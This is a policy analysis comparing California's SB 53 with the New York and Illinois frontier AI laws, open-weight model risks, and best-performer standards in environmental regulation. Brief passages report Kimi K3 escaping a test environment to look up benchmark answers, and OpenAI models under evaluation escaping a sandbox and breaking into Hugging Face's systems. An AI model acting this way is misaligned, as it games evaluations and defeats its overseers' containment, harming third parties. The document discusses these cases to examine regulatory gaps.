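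Other laboratories can build capable models using far less training compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model that uses 23 billion parameters per token and would need to train on about 725 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The model beat both GPT-5.6 models it was compared with on a test of banking tasks, but trailed the closed models on expert-level science. Willison reported that an Alibaba model with only 27 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a broad index of capabilities.

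SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to report every year from 2027 on whether the thresholds need updating, as Singer and Phillips-Robins explain. Adopting the EU's compute threshold would probably cover Kimi K3, though Moonshot would owe the full set of duties only if it also exceeded the revenue threshold. The small Alibaba model would still not be covered unless it had trained on more than 60 trillion tokens. To cover such models, California would need to consider a model's capabilities as well as its training compute.

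### Models that nobody can recall

All four Chinese companies have released the weights of leading models. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that K3's licence lets developers download, modify and run the model themselves. Forkast said the files total 1.4 terabytes, small enough for one ordinary hard drive, and that people can run copies offline.

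If a problem emerges after an open release, the developer can publish a safer version and a court could fine the developer, but the old copies keep working and neither can retrieve them. The developer also can't see what people do on their own machines, so it may never learn of an incident that it would have to report.

A law therefore has to affect an open model before its release, by making the developer test it, remove dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private. SB 53 requires these steps only of the companies it covers, and only if their frameworks promise them.

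The UK AI Security Institute warned that open models' growing hacking capabilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reported. The further open models lag behind closed ones, the longer that risk takes to follow a new closed model.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Scores on a general index | 93 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
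| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka (2026) made the most recent estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by finding the first closed model to reach the best open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only public models, so the gap to the laboratories' private ones is probably larger.

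Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) based its figure on METR's data. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models on hacking. The UK institute had put the hacking gap at six to ten months at the start of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

### Chinese rules and voluntary promises

Chinese developers face regulation at home, and in one respect it is stricter than California's. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company whose public service could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should test their models, which should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they ought not to answer.

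But these rules mainly address content, including politically forbidden material, discrimination and breaches of privacy. They also apply to services for the public in China, so they don't clearly cover model weights downloaded abroad. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, does discuss weapons and loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed an industry association's voluntary commitments on testing and transparency. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have still not published a framework. The Future of Life Institute concluded that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety. It called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

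### The hacking data that Moonshot removed

Before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during later training (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept ordinary coding tasks.

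Moonshot then measured the effect with a test that gives a model a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing, with the usual defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported the scores of two other open models on the same test.

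| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model is still very good at hacking. But it moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what open models can do. The change also stays with every copy of the model, unlike a filter on a company's own servers, though someone with enough skill and computing power could train the missing abilities back in.

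Moonshot ran the test itself, so outsiders can't check its comparison with closed models. Maier still considers the with-and-without comparison rare and useful, and suggests asking other developers for the same. SB 53 would not have required Moonshot to publish it.

Moonshot had several reasons to be careful. The White House accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Mozilla also reported that the US government debated a ban on open models over the summer before deciding against one. Any of these could have influenced Moonshot more than a Californian law that probably doesn't apply to it.

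### The objection from competition

A law that burdens the companies that already take safety seriously, but not their least careful rivals, could shift business to those rivals. Axios described K3 as a near-frontier model that cost 40% less than its competitors and that companies could run themselves. Customers who switch to K3 move from a developer that has published a safety framework to one that SB 53 probably doesn't cover.

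SB 53 adds too little cost to explain much of that price difference. The objection is stronger against a law that delays releases. The EU Code suggests a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. That is four weeks, nearly a third of the 93-day lead Raschka measured. Developers can do some testing before a model is finished, so the delay would often be shorter, but a three-month lead doesn't leave room for many such requirements.

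One reply is that the covered companies build the most capable models, so new dangers should usually appear there first. If a leader reports that its model can find flaws in common software, other companies have perhaps three to seven months to fix them before anyone can download a model with similar skills. SB 53's reports therefore help people prepare even for models from developers it doesn't cover. But the short lag also means the leaders' safeguards protect the public only for those months, unless the developers of open models add their own.

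DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not yet produced safety frameworks, although the leaders' frameworks have been public since 2023. This counts against another reply, that foreign companies may copy what the leaders publish. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether one jurisdiction's rules spread to others. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply detailed safety documents only where the law requires them. The other is that rules that change the model itself spread further, because making a different model for each market is expensive. SB 53 mostly requires documents, so it gives foreign developers little reason to change anything elsewhere. Few other governments add to the pressure. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

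The leaders may influence Moonshot more through the models they release. Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by stating that the model was still worse at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that principle, each more dangerous closed model allows Moonshot to release more dangerous weights a few months later. If a law led the American companies to hold such a model back, Moonshot's principle would require it to wait too, though nobody could enforce that.

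## Attempts to raise the standard in California, New York and Illinois

California would have to change SB 53 to cover Moonshot and other developers below its thresholds. Critics of codification doubt that legislators will keep updating such laws. They expect other states to copy the first law, and the state that passed it to treat the problem as solved, while AI continues to advance. New York and Illinois have both legislated since SB 53, and an incident in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in all three laws. These events provide some evidence of how readily legislators raise the legal minimum.

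### How New York came to adopt California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. ARI said the bill required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and safeguards, and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The state could therefore have challenged a developer's safeguards as inadequate even if the developer had followed its own framework. The bill also covered more models than SB 53. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, says it included some smaller models that cost as little as $5 million to build.

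Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in the law firm DWT's summary *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They repealed the original text and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53, including legislative findings that closely follow California's.

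New York replaced its stricter bill with the looser terms of California's existing law, SB 53, which is consistent with lock-in. But New York might not have passed a stronger law without SB 53. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 when no other state's law offered a compromise, and Hochul might also have vetoed a bill she considered too broad if California's text hadn't given her a version she was willing to sign.

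### The three laws compared

The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
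| Large developers | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail how" it "handles" the same ten | California's wording |
| Changes to the framework | New version and justification within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Report on each model | By the time of release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
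| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The state must agree to any other schedule | As in New York |
| Definition of a critical safety incident | Four parts | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection and an anonymous channel | No provisions in the act | Much the same as California |
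| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Every year, with a share of the state's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The two later laws kept most of California's structure. None of the three sets a minimum level of safety, and all three let a developer weaken its framework if it publishes a justification. Legislators in New York and Illinois may have kept this approach because they thought California had made the right choice. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

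New York's most useful change for constraining laggards may be its requirement that a framework describe "in detail" how the developer handles its thresholds and safeguards. California left it unclear how much a company must write about each topic. Birch, the imaginary developer that promises only suitable methods and proportionate safeguards, would find it harder to comply in New York. So might xAI, whose June framework relies on unpublished risk tiers. xAI could try to redact the tiers as trade secrets, but it would then have to explain the redaction.

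New York also gave an office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules under the act. The office may consider new reporting and publication requirements without waiting for the legislature, but its power doesn't clearly extend to tests or safeguards. California gave no agency a similar power.

New York bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a registration statement, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not safety. Failing to file carries a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should help outsiders see which developers accept that the law covers them. It has been unclear, for example, whether Meta's Muse Spark crossed the compute threshold.

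### What the Illinois audits can find

Legislators in California removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and Illinois has now adopted one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond California and New York. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Illinois act's rules on frameworks and disclosure.

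The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Its report must describe any significant violations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An auditor conducting such an audit of xAI in 2026 would probably have found the late model card for Grok 4.5 and the framework revision that apparently came without a justification. The auditor would also have had to consider who at xAI is responsible for following the framework.

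An audit would do less to fix a weak framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". In the earlier example, Alder would fail because it broke its precise promises, while Birch could pass after doing the same tests. Audits could strengthen the incentive to promise little, because they make it more likely that someone will discover a broken promise.

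The auditor's independence also has limits. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the findings, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that wants to keep a client therefore has some reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in financial auditing. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

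One state's audit rule can still affect the whole country. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together create a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers offer the same models nationwide. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions fit, since the definitions match but some duties differ. A developer that operates in all three states has to meet the strictest version of each duty, so the minimum for OpenAI or xAI will rise in 2028 even if California never amends SB 53. Avoiding Illinois would be unattractive, particularly if other states adopt similar rules. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

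### SB 53's annual review

When Newsom signed SB 53, his office announced that the state's Department of Technology would recommend "appropriate updates to the law" every year (Governor of California, 2025). The act gives the department a narrower task. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the department must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. The department need not consider what a framework must contain, what counts as an incident, or how large the fines should be.

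The department also can't change the definitions itself and can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Reason Foundation, which generally supports the law, wonders whether the department can persuade legislators to act.

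Delay matters because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Reason Foundation writes that this efficiency often doubles every 16 months. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and legislators pass a bill that takes effect in January 2028, the change will come 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If efficiency keeps doubling at that rate, a developer could by then match a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2025 with about 3 × 10^25, less than a third of the current threshold.

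The department could recommend a definition based on capabilities instead, but the act's criteria discourage one. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does reasonably well on the first two, since developers plan their training runs in advance, while nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. The department must also align its definitions with federal ones where that fits the act's purposes, so a narrow federal definition could limit California's.

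New York and Illinois have broader reviews. Their agencies may use annual reports to recommend any change to their laws, but the first report is not due until 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Why the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

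The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but such an attack is reportable only if it causes catastrophic harm. Loss of control is reportable when it causes less harm, but only if it kills or injures someone. A model can therefore escape its developer's control and break into another company's systems without triggering either provision.

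KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a further reason, that the act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but this overstates the exclusion. It appears only in the provision on models that deceive their developers and covers only tests designed to elicit that deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking skill.

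New York and Illinois had already copied the definition, Illinois only ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Neither law would have required a report either, even if it had been in force. Their most visible improvement on SB 53 was to shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but they did not widen the range of incidents that a developer must report.

A small amendment to SB 53 could narrow the gap. The act's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of model weights that damages property, even if nobody is hurt. If the provision on loss of control had also included damage to property, it might well have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the act defines property to include intangible property. In New York, the office could perhaps require reports of smaller incidents through its own rules, without changing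 the statute.

Attorneys general outside California, New York and Illinois responded under older laws. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter from 15 of them. They wrote that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to preserve documents about the attack, earlier intrusions and its oversight of tests. They also asked OpenAI to stop evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it ran them safely.

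That request went further than anything SB 53 requires, though it was made in a letter, not a court order. A long halt could also mean that developers release models without knowing how dangerous they are, because they use hacking tests to find out whether a model needs stronger safeguards. A rule on how to isolate and monitor such tests would address the escape more directly.

### OpenAI's request and the missing amendment

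OpenAI asked for a rule of roughly that kind on August 21. It said in a public post that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). By most accounts, OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) linked the change of position to the Hugging Face attack.

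*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes two proposals. One would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. The other would require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Both concern conduct, whereas most of SB 53 concerns disclosure.

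No amendment to SB 53 appears to have passed by early December. OpenAI's timing made one unlikely in 2026, because California's legislature normally has to pass bills by the end of August in an election year. Legislators were still discussing what to do in the autumn. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported on October 28 that they had questioned AI executives and experts at a committee hearing. In November, the report to Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards.

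Wiener's comments also suggest that SB 53 hasn't satisfied its supporters. In July he told KQED that he still considered the law strong but the work wasn't done. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener thought Newsom should have signed the original, broader bill. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, a risk that none of the three laws specifically mentions.

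So far, legislators have not treated SB 53 as the upper limit on what they can ask for. Illinois has asked for more, and California is considering doing so. But California's own minimum standard has not risen, even though the gap in the incident definition is well known, a small amendment could narrow it, and a leading developer has asked for a stronger law. The 2027 legislative session will be a better test because legislators will have had time to respond.

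### The objection that regulation protects the leaders

OpenAI's request raised an old suspicion that companies ask for regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, who argued that the proposed rules would push costs onto smaller developers and create a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it was seeking fewer state rules. It wrote to Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

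Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a new requirement adds $1 to a leader's monthly cost of serving each customer and $3 to its rivals' costs. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by $2, the leader earns $1 more per customer each month.

Even a rule that costs every company the same amount can favour large ones. If an audit and the staff to support it cost $20 million a year, that is 2% of a company's revenue if it takes in $1 billion, but only 0.04% if it takes in $50 billion. The smaller company may decide not to compete at the frontier, which would leave the larger one with fewer rivals.

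SB 53's thresholds weaken this argument considerably. A start-up with $50 million in revenue has no duty to write a framework, and it would pay nothing for OpenAI's proposed monitoring if the legislature imposed that requirement only on large developers. Kimura's concern depends on the new duties eventually applying to more companies. Under the existing thresholds, they would apply mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta can afford compliance at least as easily as OpenAI can.

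The rule would also do little to hold back a cheaper competitor like Moonshot, which probably falls below the compute threshold, or a well-funded American laboratory with little revenue. It would therefore be a poor way for OpenAI to handicap cheaper rivals, if that were its main aim.

In a post quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and had delayed its research. It had also paused some internal work on a model called Astra until stronger security was in place. A law could still benefit OpenAI by imposing similar work and delays on large rivals that had not yet taken these steps. It would also help OpenAI present itself as responsible after the attack.

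But that is also how codification is supposed to work. Making a laggard monitor its models costs the laggard money, so raising rivals' costs doesn't count against a rule. A critic would also have to show, for example, that the costs fall on companies whose models pose little danger, or that a cheaper rule would protect the public equally well. Kimura himself accepted that the rules might both favour OpenAI and be necessary.

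The objection would become stronger if legislators lowered the revenue threshold to reach the developers that SB 53 now misses. A company just above a lower threshold would face the same audit as Google. New York's fees could add to the burden, because the act divides the office's costs among large developers in "pro rata shares" without specifying whether they depend on revenue. States could limit the burden by basing fees on revenue and giving smaller companies fewer duties, as long as the remaining duties address the risks of their models.

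### How federal law could turn a minimum into a maximum

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. It can set a national minimum and let states demand more, or it can set a national rule and forbid states to add to it. In the second case, the same text becomes a maximum on what the law may require, though developers could still do more voluntarily.

California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several of the companies are based, therefore can't require the audits that the state legislature left out. The Illinois General Assembly likewise reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state.

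If Congress adopted SB 53's text as an exclusive national rule, Illinois would lose its audits, New York would lose its power to add reporting requirements, and both would lose their 72-hour deadline. No state could close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. SB 53 itself wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

All three states let developers meet state incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also includes comparable independent audits. These provisions avoid duplicate reports without lowering the minimum requirements, but they work only if Congress leaves the state laws in place.

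President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, before New York and Illinois had finished legislating. It directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or rely on powers Congress had already given them. In the order, Trump objected to the prospect of "50 discordant" state standards. That objection is less convincing when states copy California's definitions, which may be another reason the three laws are so similar. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

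ARI argues against using SB 53 as the federal standard because of four gaps in the act. The act has no systematic way to verify compliance. It sets no standard for how good a company's commitments must be, and it doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already in use. Updating the act requires new legislation. The act also gives the government no emergency powers if a catastrophe is imminent.

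The point about updating matters most for lock-in. ARI notes that legislatures like California's pass hundreds of bills a year, and that California can probably revise SB 53 when it needs to, whereas Congress can take years to change a law even when most people agree it should. The same words are therefore more likely to become outdated in a federal statute. ARI wants a federal agency to be able to change which developers the law covers, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they must report, and to turn the best industry practices into binding standards.

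The later state laws have filled some of these gaps. Illinois added verification, and New York made some updating possible. New York's original bill would have set a standard for safeguards, but the amended act doesn't, and none of the three laws provides the emergency powers that ARI describes. A federal version of SB 53 that overrode state laws would remove these gains. It would also come before most of the evidence the state laws were meant to produce, since California's first incident summary is due in January 2027 and Illinois's first audits will not begin until 2028.

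As of December 4, 2026, three major federal proposals were before members of Congress, and none would override stronger state laws, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would therefore raise the minimum well above SB 53 while leaving states free to go further.

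The proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms their models cause. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

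None of the three had become law, and their sponsors may have to bargain for votes. Pre-emption is an obvious concession, since many companies would accept stricter federal rules in return for relief from state ones. Anthropic's June proposal offers one possible compromise, in which federal law would displace state law only on the functions it takes over. The effect on states would depend largely on how Congress defined those functions. If federal law took over only testing models before release, Illinois could keep its audits and California could still widen its definition of an incident.

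## Clean-air and energy-efficiency standards set by the best performers

The frontier AI laws are too new to show what codification does over decades, but the US Clean Air Act and Japan's Top Runner programme have long records. Both measure how well the best companies perform and require the others to catch up, so they apply the idea behind SB 53 much more strictly than SB 53 does.

### How the Clean Air Act sets its minimum

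Until 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated toxic air pollutants one at a time, based on the health risk of each. It regulated only seven in two decades (Fraas and Egorenkov 2018, *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*). Congress then told the agency to set standards industry by industry, starting from what the cleanest plants already achieved. This let the EPA act without first deciding how much of each chemical was safe.

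Section 112(d) of the Act, in the U.S. Code (2014), requires the limit for existing plants to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of plants for which the EPA has data. In an industry with fewer than 30 plants, the EPA uses the best five. A new plant must at least match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA may set a stricter limit if it considers the cost reasonable, but Fraas and Egorenkov note that it has generally adopted the minimum. States may also set stricter limits.

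The Act requires the EPA to review each standard at least every eight years in light of new technology. Within eight years of setting the first standard, the EPA must also assess the remaining health risk and tighten the limit if the public lacks "an ample margin of safety". Without that assessment, a standard based on the best plants could leave the public at risk if those plants were themselves dangerous.

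### A worked example

Suppose 50 paint factories of equal size all emit the same toxic solvent.

| Factories | Emissions before the rule (kg per tonne of paint) | Required cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanest 4 | 2, 3, 4 and 4 | None |
| Next 2 | 5 and 6 | To 4 |
| Next 20 | 8 each | To 4 |
| Next 16 | 12 each | To 4 |
| Dirtiest 8 | 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 34, 36 and 40 | To 4 |

The cleanest 12% of the 50 factories, six in all, emit a total of 24 kg. Their average of 4 kg becomes the limit, ignoring any allowance for normal variation. Four factories already comply and 46 must change, including two of the six that set the standard. The industry's emissions fall by 68%, and the eight dirtiest factories account for about half of the reduction. Any new factory may emit no more than 2 kg.

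The limit does little to stop the cleanest factory from polluting more. That factory could double its emissions from 2 kg to 4 kg and still comply.

The limit also depends on which factories the EPA compares. The Act lets it distinguish between classes, types and sizes of plant. Suppose the eight dirtiest factories persuade the EPA to put them in their own category because they use a different process. The best five of the eight average 26 kg, so that becomes their limit. The eight then have to cut their combined emissions by 16% instead of 87%, and three of them don't have to change at all. Congress told the EPA to treat boat manufacturing as a separate category when regulating styrene, unless doing so would conflict with the Act's goals.

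A plant can also try to leave the scheme. The strictest standards apply to plants that could emit at least 10 tons a year of one toxic pollutant or 25 tons of all toxic pollutants combined. The EPA used to hold a plant to its standard even after its emissions fell below those thresholds. The agency withdrew that policy in 2018, and Declet-Barreto, Goldman and colleagues (2020) warned in *Hazardous Air Pollutant Emissions Implications under 2018 Guidance on US Clean Air* that emissions could rise. For example, a plant that had cut its emissions to 4 tons could leave the scheme and let them climb back to almost 10.

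### What happened to the laggards

The most detailed evidence comes from paper mills. *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2015) followed about 150 of them from 1991 to 2009. In 1998 the EPA issued a joint rule that subjected some mills to strict air standards, others to strict air and water standards, and the rest to neither. This allowed Gray and Shadbegian to compare changes at regulated and unregulated mills. The table shows the estimated reductions relative to the unregulated mills.

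| | EPA's prediction | Air standards only | Air and water standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic air pollutants | 59% | No significant change | 17–30% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 49% | 15–52% | 36–58% |
| Chloroform | 99% | Some reduction | 99% to air, 96% to water |

The chloroform result is due more to the water standards, which did not use the 12 percent formula, than to the air standards. Where only the air standards applied, they had little measurable effect on toxic emissions.

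One reason is that many mills had already changed. The industry's discharges of dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of bleaching, fell from 70 grams in 1992 to 15 grams in 1995, three years before the EPA issued the rule. The EPA expected the rule to remove only another 11 grams. States had already set dioxin limits for most of the mills that one study examined, and the public was alarmed. Gray and Shadbegian conclude that the rule's direct impact "may have been mostly about cleaning up the laggards". They add that sparing them might have weakened compliance with later rules.

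Some leaders lost out by moving early. The EPA's 1993 proposal would have pushed mills towards an expensive oxygen treatment, and some mills installed it. The final rule didn't require it, and the owners of those mills asked the EPA for rewards.

Fraas and Egorenkov compared regulated plants in five industries with similar plants that the EPA had not yet regulated. Emissions at the average printing plant fell by at least 60%, more than the EPA had predicted. Paper mills cut theirs by 20–33%, at most about half of what the EPA had predicted. Oil refineries, drug makers and furniture makers showed little or no additional reduction. The data covered less than a fifth of the regulated plants in printing and furniture, and companies reported their own emissions, usually from engineering calculations. Neither study tracked the cleanest plants separately, so the effect on leaders is unknown.

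A law that only requires disclosure is more similar to SB 53. Since the late 1980s, the US Toxics Release Inventory has made factories report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. Fraas and Egorenkov report that releases fell by 37% from 1988 to 1993, but by only 10% over the next five years. Some studies found that investors marked down the shares of companies with high releases, and that those companies then cut their releases. But nobody has separated the effect of publication from that of other regulation, and early surveys found that some of the reported reductions were not real.

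### Reviews that came late

The Clean Air Act's eight-year reviews should prevent lock-in, but the EPA often missed the deadlines. On November 1, 2021, reviews were overdue for 93 of the 169 industrial categories that needed them, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022). The EPA had begun work on only 28 of the 93, and almost half were more than five years late. E&E News reported that the EPA often acted only after environmental groups sued.

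A review is also weaker than the original calculation, because the Act requires the EPA to revise a standard "as necessary" but doesn't expressly require it to work out the best 12 percent again. The formula therefore forces laggards to catch up with the leaders of one year, and later progress depends much more on the agency's judgement.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan introduced Top Runner in the late 1990s to make cars and appliances use less energy. By 2015 it covered 31 kinds of product, including building materials. According to the official guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), officials and manufacturers first measure the products on the market. They take the most efficient one as a base, add the progress they expect, and set a target for three to ten years later. The International Energy Agency's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC* (2017) reports that the 2010 target for small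 air conditioners was 3–4% above the efficiency of the best product of 2005.

The target applies to the average efficiency of the products each manufacturer sells in a category, so a manufacturer can keep selling an inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones. Suppose the target for a refrigerator is 300 kWh a year. A company that sells 3,000 refrigerators using 280 kWh and 1,000 using 360 kWh meets it exactly.

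Siderius and Nakagami (2012) compiled the results in *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS*. The expected improvement is the improvement that would have occurred if products had met the targets exactly.

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small home air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 63% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.8% | 72.5% |
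| Vending machines | 2000–2005 | 33.9% | 37.3% |
| Oil-filled transformers | 1999–2006 | 30.3% | 13.1% |

Laggards clearly improved. The share of refrigerator models that met the standard rose from 47% in 2000 to 96% in 2004, and the share of air conditioners rose from 40% to 100%. Leaders probably improved too, because the targets started from the best products on the market, and where the average product beat its target by a wide margin, the old leaders were no longer exceptional.

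But these are before-and-after figures with no unregulated comparison group. Manufacturers might have improved anyway, and Japan also used energy labels, green purchasing by government and tax cuts for efficient cars. Siderius and Nakagami point out that targets which companies met so easily may have been too lax. Manufacturers help to set the targets, and officials exclude some unusual products from the calculation, such as those using a technology with a tiny market share. Setting or revising a standard also took five to six years on average.

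Enforcement relies mostly on embarrassment. The government can advise a company that falls well short of its target, publish the advice and then issue an order. *Japan's Top Runner Programme*, a profile of the policy, reports that the government had never needed to act because companies kept meeting their targets. Siderius and Nakagami doubt that embarrassment would work as well on foreign companies or little-known brands. The same doubt applies to AI developers that care little about their reputation for safety.

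The categories again create odd incentives. For 2010, the target was 16.0 km per litre for a petrol car weighing 1,260 kg and 13.0 for one weighing 1,270 kg, so a manufacturer could lower a car's target by almost a fifth by making it 10 kg heavier. The 2015 targets used 16 weight classes instead of nine, which made most of these steps smaller. Categories also let total energy use grow. Transformers did worse than expected because buyers switched to larger ones, which lose more energy.

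### Whether a minimum makes leaders improve

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models how a leading company responds when a law forces its rival to improve. In the model, companies invest in quality and then compete on price. Without a standard, one company sells a good product at a high price and the other sells a basic one cheaply. This difference lets both charge more. A minimum standard makes the products more alike, so price competition intensifies. The leader then improves its own product to regain some distance, but by less than the laggard does, so the gap still narrows.

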